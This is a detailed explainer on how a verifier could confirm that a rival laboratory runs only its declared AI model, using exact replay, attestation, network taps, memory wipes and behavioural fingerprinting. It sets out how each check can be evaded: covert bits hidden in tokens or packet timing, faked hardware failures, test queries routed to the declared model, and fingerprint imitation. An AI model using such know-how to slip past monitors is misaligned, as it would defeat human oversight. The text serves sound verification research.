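Ordinary settings such as temperature and seed come on top. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it costs one whole number per pass. (If the server mixes reading and writing in the same pass, it also has to record which requests were doing which, and their lengths.)

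The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference in Cankaya's experiments, but they might in other systems. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. With one common 8-bit format, the results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch, because the software sets its rounding scale from all the inputs together. A verifier checking such a system would need the whole batch.

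The prover can hash one set of activations near the end of the computation, such as those at the last layer for the last token of a long text, instead of storing every internal value. Nearly any earlier change alters those activations and therefore the hash, so the verifier gets a pass or fail. A failure means that at least one item in the record is wrong, but not necessarily the weights. Comparing the activations themselves may help identify which item, since Cankaya found that changes of numerical format had the largest effects and changes of batch size were among the smallest.

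*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes re-running only part of a model. The provider saves and hashes the activations between blocks of layers. A client then picks one block, loads it into protected memory and checks that the saved input produces the saved output. For a model the size of A, whose weights are 810 GB, this could make each check much easier to run on modest equipment.

A verifier without the prover's chips can imitate them in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). The painstaking work included building a 4 GB table of the chips' outputs for every possible input to one exponential function. On a text of 4,000 tokens, the program matched an A100 on all 71 million values compared in the attention part of one layer of Qwen3-4B. It also matched a complete pass through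 the model's 36 layers. The one remaining failure was on an H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine and 37.9% of the values in one step did not match.

The emulator could matter a great deal between rival states, because the verifier could do the checking on processors it built itself. But Qwen3-4B is far smaller than frontier models, most of which also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The emulator doesn't yet support this design, though Cankaya expects that adding it will require no new kinds of arithmetic. On real Nvidia chips, much larger mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-4.6 have already given identical results across repeated runs, so a verifier with access to matching chips could do without the emulator.

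A verifier with neither matching chips nor an emulator is much less precise. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, a change in the type of 4-bit compression was still detectable, at more than 20 times the background difference between the chips, but a change in batch size could not be distinguished from that background.

Exact replay can also give a hint of undeclared work, because a secret request added to A's batch changes the batch size, which usually changes the rounding of the declared answers. The hint is unreliable, since some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was processing input texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Routines like DeepSeek's, which give the same result for every batch size, would remove the hint.

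### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of the committed records is false. A record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − p. If the verifier checks n records, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula gives the 95% chance for 300 checks and 1% false records. For 3,000 checks and p = 0.1%, P is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, again 95.0%. The formula also works in reverse. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the records are false, and after 3,000 clean checks, at most about 0.1%. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 3/p checks.

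| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a busy laboratory needs no more checks than a quiet one, as long as both have far more records than the sample. Cankaya estimates that a daily check of 3,200 texts averaging 6,000 tokens, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, needs about three high-end server processors, or at least 30 once the overhead of imitating the rounding is included. By the same arithmetic, model A, with 405 billion parameters, would need at least 110. This is very little hardware compared with a data centre full of AI chips.

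A small percentage of false records can still hide a lot of work, though. If a laboratory handles 10 million requests a day and a secret model answers 5,000 of them for a small research team, then p is 0.05%. At 3,000 checks a day, a verifier would have a 78% chance of finding a false record in one day and a 95% chance in two. So a verifier who keeps sampling will probably catch ongoing use of a secret model within days, but might miss use that lasts only an afternoon.

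The formula assumes that every check gives the right verdict. If a check detects only half of the false records, the verifier needs twice as many checks, about 6,000 instead of 3,000 for p = 0.1%. False alarms are a bigger problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest records would produce about 30 false accusations in 3,000 checks of an honest laboratory, which is a strong argument for exact replay.

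It also assumes that the violations are among the committed records, since work that never enters the log leaves p at zero.

### A lightly fine-tuned descendant

The first of the three possible secrets is a descendant of A. The laboratory might train A a little further on its own research code and let the new version answer requests that the log attributes to A. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Cankaya report a test on fine-tuned weights, so the sensitivity of both methods to fine-tuning has to be inferred.

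The closest measured case to fine-tuning is numerical compression, which also changes many weights slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights lowered the match rate from about 99% to 97%. Fine-tuning is meant to change what a model does, so a useful fine-tune probably changes at least that many tokens on its intended tasks, though it might change hardly any on unrelated requests.

Suppose the descendant changes only one extra token in 1,000, while honest re-runs already differ at one token in 100. A verifier who only counted mismatches would need about 160,000 tokens, or some 260 answers of 600 tokens each, to detect the descendant 95% of the time with 1% false alarms, assuming the honest rate is known exactly. DiFR's token score should need fewer because it also accounts for how implausible each mismatch is. These estimates assume that the descendant wrote every answer. If it wrote only one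 in 10, the average would shift a tenth as far and the verifier would need roughly 100 times as many tokens.

Exact replay does much better here because a correct record should produce no mismatches. If one token in 1,000 changes, a 600-token answer has a 45% chance of containing at least one mismatch. If the descendant wrote 1% of the records, about 660 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. The laboratory could evade the token check only if the descendant's answers were identical to A's, and then it would have gained nothing by using the descendant for those answers.

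DiFR's measured sensitivity is therefore probably enough to catch a noticeably different model that has taken over most of A's work, but nobody has shown that it can catch a light fine-tune used occasionally. Exact replay should catch both, provided the five records are accurate and the verifier has matching chips or a working emulator. Researchers could fill this gap, probably with little compute, by training an open model for one, 10 and 100 further steps and counting how many tokens each method needs to tell the copies from the original.

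## How would a verifier notice a model that was never declared?

A laboratory could pass every check on A and still run a second model next to it, perhaps on very little hardware. An 8-bit copy of a successor as large as A would take up 405 GB and fit on a single eight-chip server. In a facility with 10,000 chips, that server would account for 0.08% of the chips.

Training a successor takes more chips, though perhaps not many more. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, where 1% of the capacity goes to undeclared work. Those 100 chips would take 10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This rough estimate suggests that accounting for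 99% of a large facility's capacity is not enough to rule out a training run of that size.

To test the completeness claim, the verifier therefore needs evidence about the chips themselves. This evidence could come from signed reports the chips produce, records of traffic on their cables, or timed tests of their memory.

### Chips that report what they load

Hardware attestation is a way for a chip to record the software it loads and sign the record. Gloria Z explains how this works in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter:

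1. When the chip powers on, it hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the hash into a protected register. If M is the register's value, the update is M_new = H(M_old | H(next piece)), so the final value depends on everything loaded and on the order.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which stops the operator from replying with an old report.
3. The chip puts the register's value and the random number into a report, and signs it with a key that belongs to that chip alone.
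4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the register's value with the one that approved software would give.

The approved software could start with a small program that hashes the weights and stops if the hash is not in the registry. Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models, already uses a similar first-stage program. That program enforces a configuration file, collects reports from the attached graphics chips and adds the results to the signed report.

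A setting that an attestation report doesn't measure can change what the software does without changing the report. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it found that incomplete measurements were a major source of weaknesses. Gloria Z thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for attestation to fail.

The software can also change after it starts. In *WarpGuard* (2026), the prover supplies traces of the steps that the processor and graphics chip took, and the verifier compares them with a map of the permitted steps. This should expose unapproved code. But two models with the same architecture can follow the same steps with different weights, so the weights would still need a separate check.

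The worst problem for the completeness claim is that one physical machine can host several virtual machines, each isolated from the rest. A report from the virtual machine running model A covers only that virtual machine, so it would look exactly the same if the operator started another one with a different model. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole". The verifier would need a report from every chip in the building, each covering the whole chip.

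One proposed remedy is a guarantee processor, a separate secure chip that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this idea and an alternative that spreads small security blocks across the AI chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and would stop its part of the chip when a licensed allowance of computation ran out. Ten thousand blocks would use the equivalent of about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Either design could in principle tie the licence to registered weights, so that the chip would run only those.

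Nobody had a working prototype of these chips when Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026. The survey cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough are in use. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but their designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary.

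### Trusting the manufacturer

Suppose China inspects an American laboratory whose chips come from Nvidia. The signature on each report traces back to keys that Nvidia controls, and anyone with access to those keys could sign a report for any software without having the chip. AMD and Intel, the other main suppliers of this technology, are American too. The laboratory also has the chips in its own building, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on such chips.

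Inspecting the chips would not be enough. Cankaya cites research in which a tiny change to the silicon's chemistry created a flaw that was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope, because it added no circuitry. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya recommends that the field largely give up on mutually trusted AI chips.

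Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more hopeful. They suggest three ways to produce a guarantee processor that rivals could accept:

- International experts review an existing design, preferably an open-source one. This is quickest, but a suspicious state may still fear a subtle backdoor that the reviewers missed.
- The rivals design a new one together and justify each choice to one another, which makes it harder for anyone to slip in a weakness.
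- Each bloc builds its own processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks.

The last option looks the most convincing for states that deeply distrust each other, because each side needs to trust only its own chip. It needs a protected mechanism to compare the two outputs, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one enclosure inside another, with each side making one. They think doubling up might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

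The blocs would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing and imaging. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one was sampled would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For the 100 chips in Gloria Z's example, it would be less than 10%, and for a single eight-chip server, under 1%. Sampling on this scale would therefore help against a large secret training run but would do little to stop a hidden model that only answers questions. Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, including assigning chips to customers at random so that an attacker could not be sure of receiving the compromised ones.

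For now, attestation seems better suited to a government checking its own companies than to rival states checking each other.

### One request through the taps

Cankaya treats the AI chips as untrusted and collects evidence from the cables instead. The design puts chips in groups called pods, each with perhaps a few hundred chips, and allows them to communicate with the outside only through monitored links. A network tap on each link copies everything that passes. If an engineer asks A to fix a bug, the process goes like this:

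1. The request enters the pod and A's answer leaves it, mixed in with logins, file transfers and other people's requests.
2. The tap hashes the stream in slices. It cannot tell where one file ends and the next begins, which keeps it simple enough to be hard to attack.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre, and a passive splitter sends the same light to both parties. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
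4. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each run of slices contains.
5. Weeks later the verifier picks some hashes at random for re-computation in the isolated room.
6. There, computers that the two sides trust separately first rebuild the request and answer from the slices, using the manifest. After the re-run, these computers must agree on the verdict before any result leaves the room.

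Unlike with an ordinary log, the prover does not choose what goes into the record. If a hidden model's answer leaves the pod, the tap hashes it along with everything else. When the verifier samples the slice containing that answer, the prover has to show that registered weights produced it, but the registered model, A, would almost certainly have produced a different one.

However, much of the traffic, such as logins and temperature readings, is not a model's output, so re-running A cannot reproduce it. Cankaya asks readers how feasible it would be to require that everything leaving a pod follow from what went in. If a large share of the traffic had to be exempt, a hidden model's answers might be disguised as exempt traffic.

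The tap also records nothing about work whose results stay inside the pod. A small pod limits how much a hidden model can do there, but training often needs far more chips than one pod holds. The verifier then has to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the much busier links inside it. Engineers don't yet know whether optical splitters can handle those internal links. The outer links look easier to tap. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to record its traffic, and that mid-range programmable chips can hash data at 800 gigabits a second.

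Like the other proposals, the design covers only known facilities. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of the same paper, objected that rivals would at least need to trust a system for tracking chips. Cankaya agreed but treated this as a problem more for politics than for technology.

### The Oxford gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four co-authors and published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, covers one part of this system in more detail. It specifies a gateway for the edge of a data centre with 100,000 chips or more, but leaves the later re-computation to other work. In the system overview, the preferred design for chips that are only running models puts the taps around much smaller pods, so that more of the activity crosses a monitored link.

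The prover could hide a message in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the timing of packets or spare fields in their headers. To prevent this, the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, and it overwrites the spare fields with random numbers. To generate each random number, the prover and verifier each commit to a number before either reveals theirs. The gateway then combines the two bit by bit, giving 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

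Some capacity for hidden messages remains. If re-runs tolerate a little rounding, each token that A writes could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to move a terabyte in under three days. A 600-token answer takes up at most about 10,000 bits, so this channel could also carry some 4,000 of a hidden model's answers every second. Exact replay would remove most of it. The paper estimates that faked hardware failures would then leave about 1,000 bits a day, and at that rate a single answer would take 10 days.

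But even 1,000 bits a day might matter for research. If a hidden model tested 1,000 ways of training its successor, the laboratory would need only 10 bits to learn which one had worked best. The paper acknowledges that the gateway makes it hard to get results out but does not prevent the hidden work. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming in.

No one has yet tested the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical link at the edge of a data centre, although earlier devices with a similar purpose have reached that speed. The authors expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is useful only if the data centre has no other way to communicate, and ensuring that would require guards, sensors and inspections.

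### Filling the memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere, so a verifier could also test what the machines hold in memory. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks for the contents of a randomly chosen location and times the reply. A fast, correct reply suggests that the data was at that location.

The timing matters because a machine could fetch the data from elsewhere. According to Cankaya, a server typically takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own main memory and 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server over a fast network. A well-placed probe should be able to tell the two apart, but to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has demonstrated this over a network.

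Even if a verifier confirms that A is in memory, another model could be there too. On a server with 640 GB of chip memory, an 8-bit copy of A leaves 235 GB, part of which A needs for its working data. To rule out a second model, the verifier can have the prover fill all the memory with random-looking data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the prover can return them in time, it must have overwritten whatever was there before.

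Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports a first test of this idea by an engineering company that works on AI verification. Sending enough random data to fill a rack with 500 TB of memory and storage would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link, so the company had the machine generate the data itself from a short seed. Each entry is a hash of its own position number n and of certain earlier entries, its "parents" p₁ to p_k:

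L(n) = H(n | L(p₁) | … | L(p_k))

To restore an entry deleted to save space, a cheat would have to recalculate the entries it depends on. Amodo Design's main processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond that the company assumed a reply takes. The company arranged the entries so that restoring a missing one takes at least 65,536 hashes.

This also makes the data slow for an honest prover to produce. Filling 130 GiB of memory as one large block would have taken about 61 hours, because the machine had to calculate about 2,000 hashes for each one it kept. Splitting the memory into many small blocks, each just hard enough to recalculate, greatly reduced the time.

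The company ran the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory along with an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled them up to one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system. Leaving out the disks, it estimated 43 minutes. Disks were much slower. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB a second averaged about 160 and took roughly an hour and 35 minutes to fill, so the 15 TB in a GB200 tray could take more than 24 hours. (These are corrected figures, because the original post had left out part of the security requirement.)

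A 43-minute wipe once a week would take 0.4% of the machine's time, which seems acceptable. A 24-hour wipe would take 14%, so Amodo Design is looking at data centres that keep their disks away from the AI chips and at wiping only part of each system at a time.

A wipe shows what was in memory only at that moment. Afterwards the prover reloads its software and models, and the taps record what comes back in. A hidden 405 GB model would have to return through a monitored link or be trained again from scratch. The verifier also has to make sure all connected machines wipe at the same time, since otherwise the prover could move the model from one to another.

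Several important steps are untested. Amodo Design has not yet published timings for the challenge itself, and nobody has wiped a whole rack at once, including the memory in its network switches. The wiping program also has to keep some memory for its own use. The company expects to reduce this to less than 1 GiB, which is too little for a large model but possibly enough for an adapter. A small adapter is typically about 0.2% of the size of its model, so one for model A would take up about 0.8 GB.

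Filling the spare memory while A keeps working would be better still. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, sketches a way to do this, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that would slow them down enormously. The note warns that it probably contains major errors and suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the chips are put in Greenland and an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together.

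Electrical measurements could add to this evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current flowing into a chip can reveal training that uses capacity the declared work leaves spare. A power meter for a whole machine is easier to install, but its readings are harder to interpret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* points out that the prover controls the chips' clock speeds and numerical formats, both of which affect how much computation the chips can do with a given amount of power.

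### What would each check reveal?

How well these checks work depends partly on which kind of undeclared successor the laboratory is hiding.

| Evidence | Descendant of A | Distilled successor | Unrelated new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation covering every chip and all loaded weights | Detects new weights, and a separate adapter only if the software measures adapters | Detects new weights | Detects new weights |
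| Taps and re-runs | Detect answers that leave the pod, but may need exact replay | Detect answers that leave the pod | Detect answers that leave the pod |
| Full memory wipe | Leaves no room for a full copy, but perhaps enough for an adapter | Leaves no room for a full copy | Leaves no room for a full copy |

The descendant is the hardest to detect, because it can be a small addition to a permitted model. A distilled successor might leave an extra clue, because it learns from A's answers. If the laboratory trained it in a different pod, a very large amount of A's text would have crossed the taps. That traffic would only be a reason to ask questions, since laboratories also collect such text for permitted purposes.

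None of these checks would reveal which kind of successor the verifier had found, because an unknown hash or unexplained traffic could come from any of the three kinds or from an honest mistake.

### Fault or violation?

Each kind of evidence can go wrong for innocent reasons. A firmware update changes the value in a chip's signed report, and a busy network can delay the reply to a memory challenge. For the taps, Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure:

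- The prover cannot produce a sampled record, or the record does not match its hash. The prover fails the check outright, even if the real cause was a broken disk, so an honest laboratory would be wise to keep several copies.
- The re-run gives a different answer. The prover may have recorded the wrong settings, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or another model may have written the answer.
- The two sides' computers disagree with each other. The system releases no result, and the investigation has to include the computers themselves.

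Even a very reliable system would raise false alarms regularly. If one honest record in 100,000 fails for technical reasons and the verifier checks 3,000 a day at each facility, each facility will have about 11 false alarms a year. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Hardware failures are harder to judge, because the verifier may see only that an answer broke off. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days. From this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates about 96 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. If failures are independent, the daily count would usually fall between about 76 and 116, so five faked failures a day would not stand out. Over 30 days, they would add 150 failures to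 an expected 2,880, a larger increase than chance would normally produce. But to detect it, the verifier would need to know the rate of genuine failures to within a few percent, and the best source for that rate is the laboratory it is inspecting.

Follow-up tests could narrow down the cause. If a second re-run succeeds, a temporary fault probably caused the first to fail. If every record from one server fails after a software update, someone probably logged the wrong version. A few failures that keep recurring, with no shared technical cause, would be more suspicious. The prover has reason to limit such investigations, because a dishonest verifier could trigger faults on purpose, and each one can leak a bit of information. Cankaya therefore suggests agreeing on a maximum fault rate in advance. How to respond when faults exceed that rate is partly a political question, and the paper asks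 for advice from people who know how nuclear, chemical and biological inspections have handled it.

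## Can a model be identified from its answers alone?

In behavioural fingerprinting, the verifier sends questions to the running system and compares its answers with those from a trusted copy of A. This tests the output claim, that the answers come from A's registered weights, and the result is statistical. The method requires much less than re-computation, which needs the laboratory's logs, or attestation and network taps, which need equipment that both sides accept.

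### Comparing two sets of answers

A basic test has four steps:

1. The verifier puts a set of prompts to the registered copy of A many times and records how often each answer appears.
2. It puts the same prompts to the running system.
3. It calculates a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It rejects the claim if the distance is above a threshold, set so that A compared with itself rarely exceeds it.

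The test's false-alarm rate is how often it rejects an honest system. Its power is how often it catches a real substitution.

Asking for a random number from 1 to 10 is a useful test because language models are bad at choosing randomly. Suppose the declared model, A, outputs "7" 70% of the time and "3" 30% of the time, while an undeclared successor outputs each half the time. In 100 answers, A gives 70 sevens on average and the successor gives 50. If the verifier rejects the model whenever it gives 58 sevens or fewer, the verifier wrongly rejects A less than 1% of the time and catches the successor about 96% of the time.

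If the successor answers only one request in ten, the share of sevens falls from 70% to 68%. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of that gap, so the verifier needs about 8,400. A successor that answered "4" 30% of the time would be far easier to detect, because A never gives that answer and a single "4" is enough to reveal the successor. The table shows the queries needed for a 95% chance of detection, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% in the middle column.

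| Share of requests the successor answers | Same two answers in different proportions | An answer that A never gives |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 100 | 9 |
| 10% | About 8,400 | 99 |
| 1% | About 830,000 | About 1,000 |

Much of the research on fingerprinting is a search for prompts that behave like the right-hand column.

### Auditing companies that sell access

These tests come from commerce. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and a customer who receives only text can't see whether the seller has compressed the model or swapped it for a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this worry into a formal test. They compare answers position by position, count how often the characters or tokens agree, and calculate

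D = (agreement within the reference answers) + (agreement within the suspect answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two sets)

In the example above, two answers from A agree 58% of the time, two answers from the successor agree 50% of the time, and an answer from A agrees with one from the successor 50% of the time, so D = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the models are identical, D is zero on average.

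In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, a test by Gao and colleagues caught compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. They then bought answers from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints (a company's connection point for one model), 11 gave answers inconsistent with the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's answers looked less varied than Meta's weights would produce, which could be due to a changed sampling setting rather than a different model.

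Outright substitution happens, especially among resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and one sold as GPT-5 looked like the much smaller GLM-4-9B. That survey, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), also ran Gao's test on three of the resellers. It warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

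### Three tests from 2026

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks models for a single word or number, such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. The paper uses ten such tasks in four languages, for 40 kinds of question. The answers differ sharply between models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53, while Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times.

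Bruckner tested 165 models. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3% with all 40 kinds of question (about 600 queries) and 10.6% with eight kinds (about 120 queries). The test would probably do worse in an inspection, since most of the impostors were unrelated models and an undeclared successor might resemble A closely. Accuracy also fell when the reference answers came from a different company's servers, with the AUC dropping from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner left out models with a hidden reasoning phase that users can't switch off. For those models, an inspector would need the laboratory to switch off the reasoning or include it in its records.

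In IRIS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the verifier asks for random strings, such as 16 random bits. A classifier trained on strings from known models estimates the probability that model A generated each one, and the verifier counts the strings that look atypical of A. In the main commercial test, the team mixed real answers from pairs of models so that 30% came from a substitute. With 80 queries, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%, and estimated the substitute's share to within about four percentage points.

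That result covers 218 of the 272 pairs. The team set aside the other 54 as too hard to separate at this budget, many of them close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3. The average also hides some bad cases, including one pair with a false-alarm rate of 55.7%. Part of the difficulty is establishing which strings A never produces. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 reference answers without a single tell-tale string can support an audit of only about 16 queries if false alarms must stay under 5%. An inspector with A's registered weights is better placed than a customer because it can generate as many reference answers as it likes.

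Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use the weights directly and need no special questions. The auditor takes one answer to each of 200 ordinary prompts and runs the claimed model over the text. For each token it compares the surprise s (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) with H, the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and calculates for the whole answer

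z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the surprise. A score of 3 means that the answer was three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own writing should be. The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores balance around zero, which absorbs differences in the seller's settings, and counts the answers still above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

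The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the claimed model, Qwen3.6-27B sold as Qwen3.8-27B. The test caught one company's version of it 33% of the time on short answers and 69% on long ones. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the test never caught the substitution more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. This is the most worrying result of the three papers for an inspector, because two consecutive releases from one developer are the closest commercial equivalent to a declared model and its undeclared successor.

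| | *One Token Is Enough* | IRIS | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Returned text and a trusted copy to query | Returned text and a trusted copy to query | Returned text and the claimed weights |
| Queries | About 120 or 600 | 80 | 200 |
| Errors | 10.6% or 7.3% equal error rate | 15% missed at 30% substitution, 1.7% false alarms, on separable pairs | At most 31% missed at 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, up to 6.9% false alarms |
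| Quantisation | Not tested separately | Often detects 4-bit weights | Treats 8-bit and some 4-bit versions as legitimate |
| Changed sampling settings | The tester fixes the temperature | Mostly ignores small temperature changes | Adjusts for temperature and allows for common penalties |
| Light fine-tune | Not tested | Not in the main experiments | Not tested |

These tests handle quantisation and settings according to what customers care about. IRIS flagged a small change of temperature in only 8% of audits, as its designers intended, but it flagged a temperature of zero in 60%. In small Qwen3 models, it detected 4-bit weights more reliably as model size increased. With the 16-bit question, 35% of answers revealed the 4-bit version at 0.6 billion parameters, and all of them did at 4 billion. API-TAIL is meant to accept 4-bit versions, but it still flagged an honest 4-bit Gemma service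 in 13.5% of audits on long answers. If an agreement registers each numerical format separately, the verifier will want a test that flags a change of format.

### Detecting a light fine-tune

Researchers have checked whether black-box tests can detect a few extra steps of training on open models, an experiment that is still missing for re-computation. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are tied. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same token every time, but at a tie, rounding noise determines the choice, so both tokens appear across repeated queries. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

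With five such prompts and three one-token answers to each, only fifteen tokens in total, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, averaged over nine models of up to 9 billion parameters. However, so few answers can cause false alarms. If the verifier used one prompt with two equally likely tokens, and raised the alarm whenever either token was missing from three answers, it would wrongly flag an unchanged model 25% of the time. With ten answers, this would fall to 0.2%.

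The test detects any change in a service since the reference was taken, so the cause could be a fine-tune or a software upgrade. Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to another.

More access makes such changes easier to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" ten times and compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Across 290 altered copies of five models, the test reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao's test. Only 23% of the commercial endpoints the researchers could reach return these probabilities, though an inspector could demand them. All the methods they compared had difficulty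 detecting LoRA adapters, which are one of the easiest ways to make an undeclared descendant of A.

### From checking a seller to checking a rival

Bruckner's case for the method assumes that a cheating seller wants to save money. To match A's answers to any everyday question, the seller would have to do something close to running A. As with re-computation, that expense would probably not deter a laboratory hiding a better model. If the laboratory recognises the verifier's questions, it can send them to A and everything else to the successor. The fingerprint would then match because A answered the test questions.

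Test questions are often easy to recognise because few people ask for 16 random bits. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple text classifier, which recognised all 13 direct requests for random output and three of four reworded ones. However, random bits placed inside an ordinary-looking log entry escaped a filter that examined outputs, and still identified the model. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless consider the main open threat to be a system that understands the purpose of a request however it is worded, which a laboratory with frontier models presumably has.

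The prover also controls the standing prompts and tools around the model, and these change its answers. In 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that added its own system prompt, although there was no evidence that the model had been substituted. An inspector could ask to test A without its prompts and tools, but the laboratory's researchers may never use it that way.

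One model can also imitate another's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, passed as a stronger one in fingerprinting audits. Published question sets are especially vulnerable, because an imitator has to match A only on those questions. Secret and changing questions make imitation harder, but nobody has shown how much harder they make it for a well-funded laboratory.

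A secret marker might resist imitation better. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have an auditor train a small adapter that makes a model favour a secret list of words when it summarises its reasoning, then check later summaries for those words. The company running the adapter has to co-operate without learning its contents, which would be difficult to ensure on a rival's own hardware. A match is also evidence only about the summary, so a different model could have written the answer.

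### Test queries and real traffic

The verifier can avoid being recognised by drawing its samples from the committed records that re-computation uses, instead of sending questions. Routing test questions to A then no longer helps the laboratory, because any record might be used as a test. To pass, the laboratory would have to make the successor's everyday answers look like A's.

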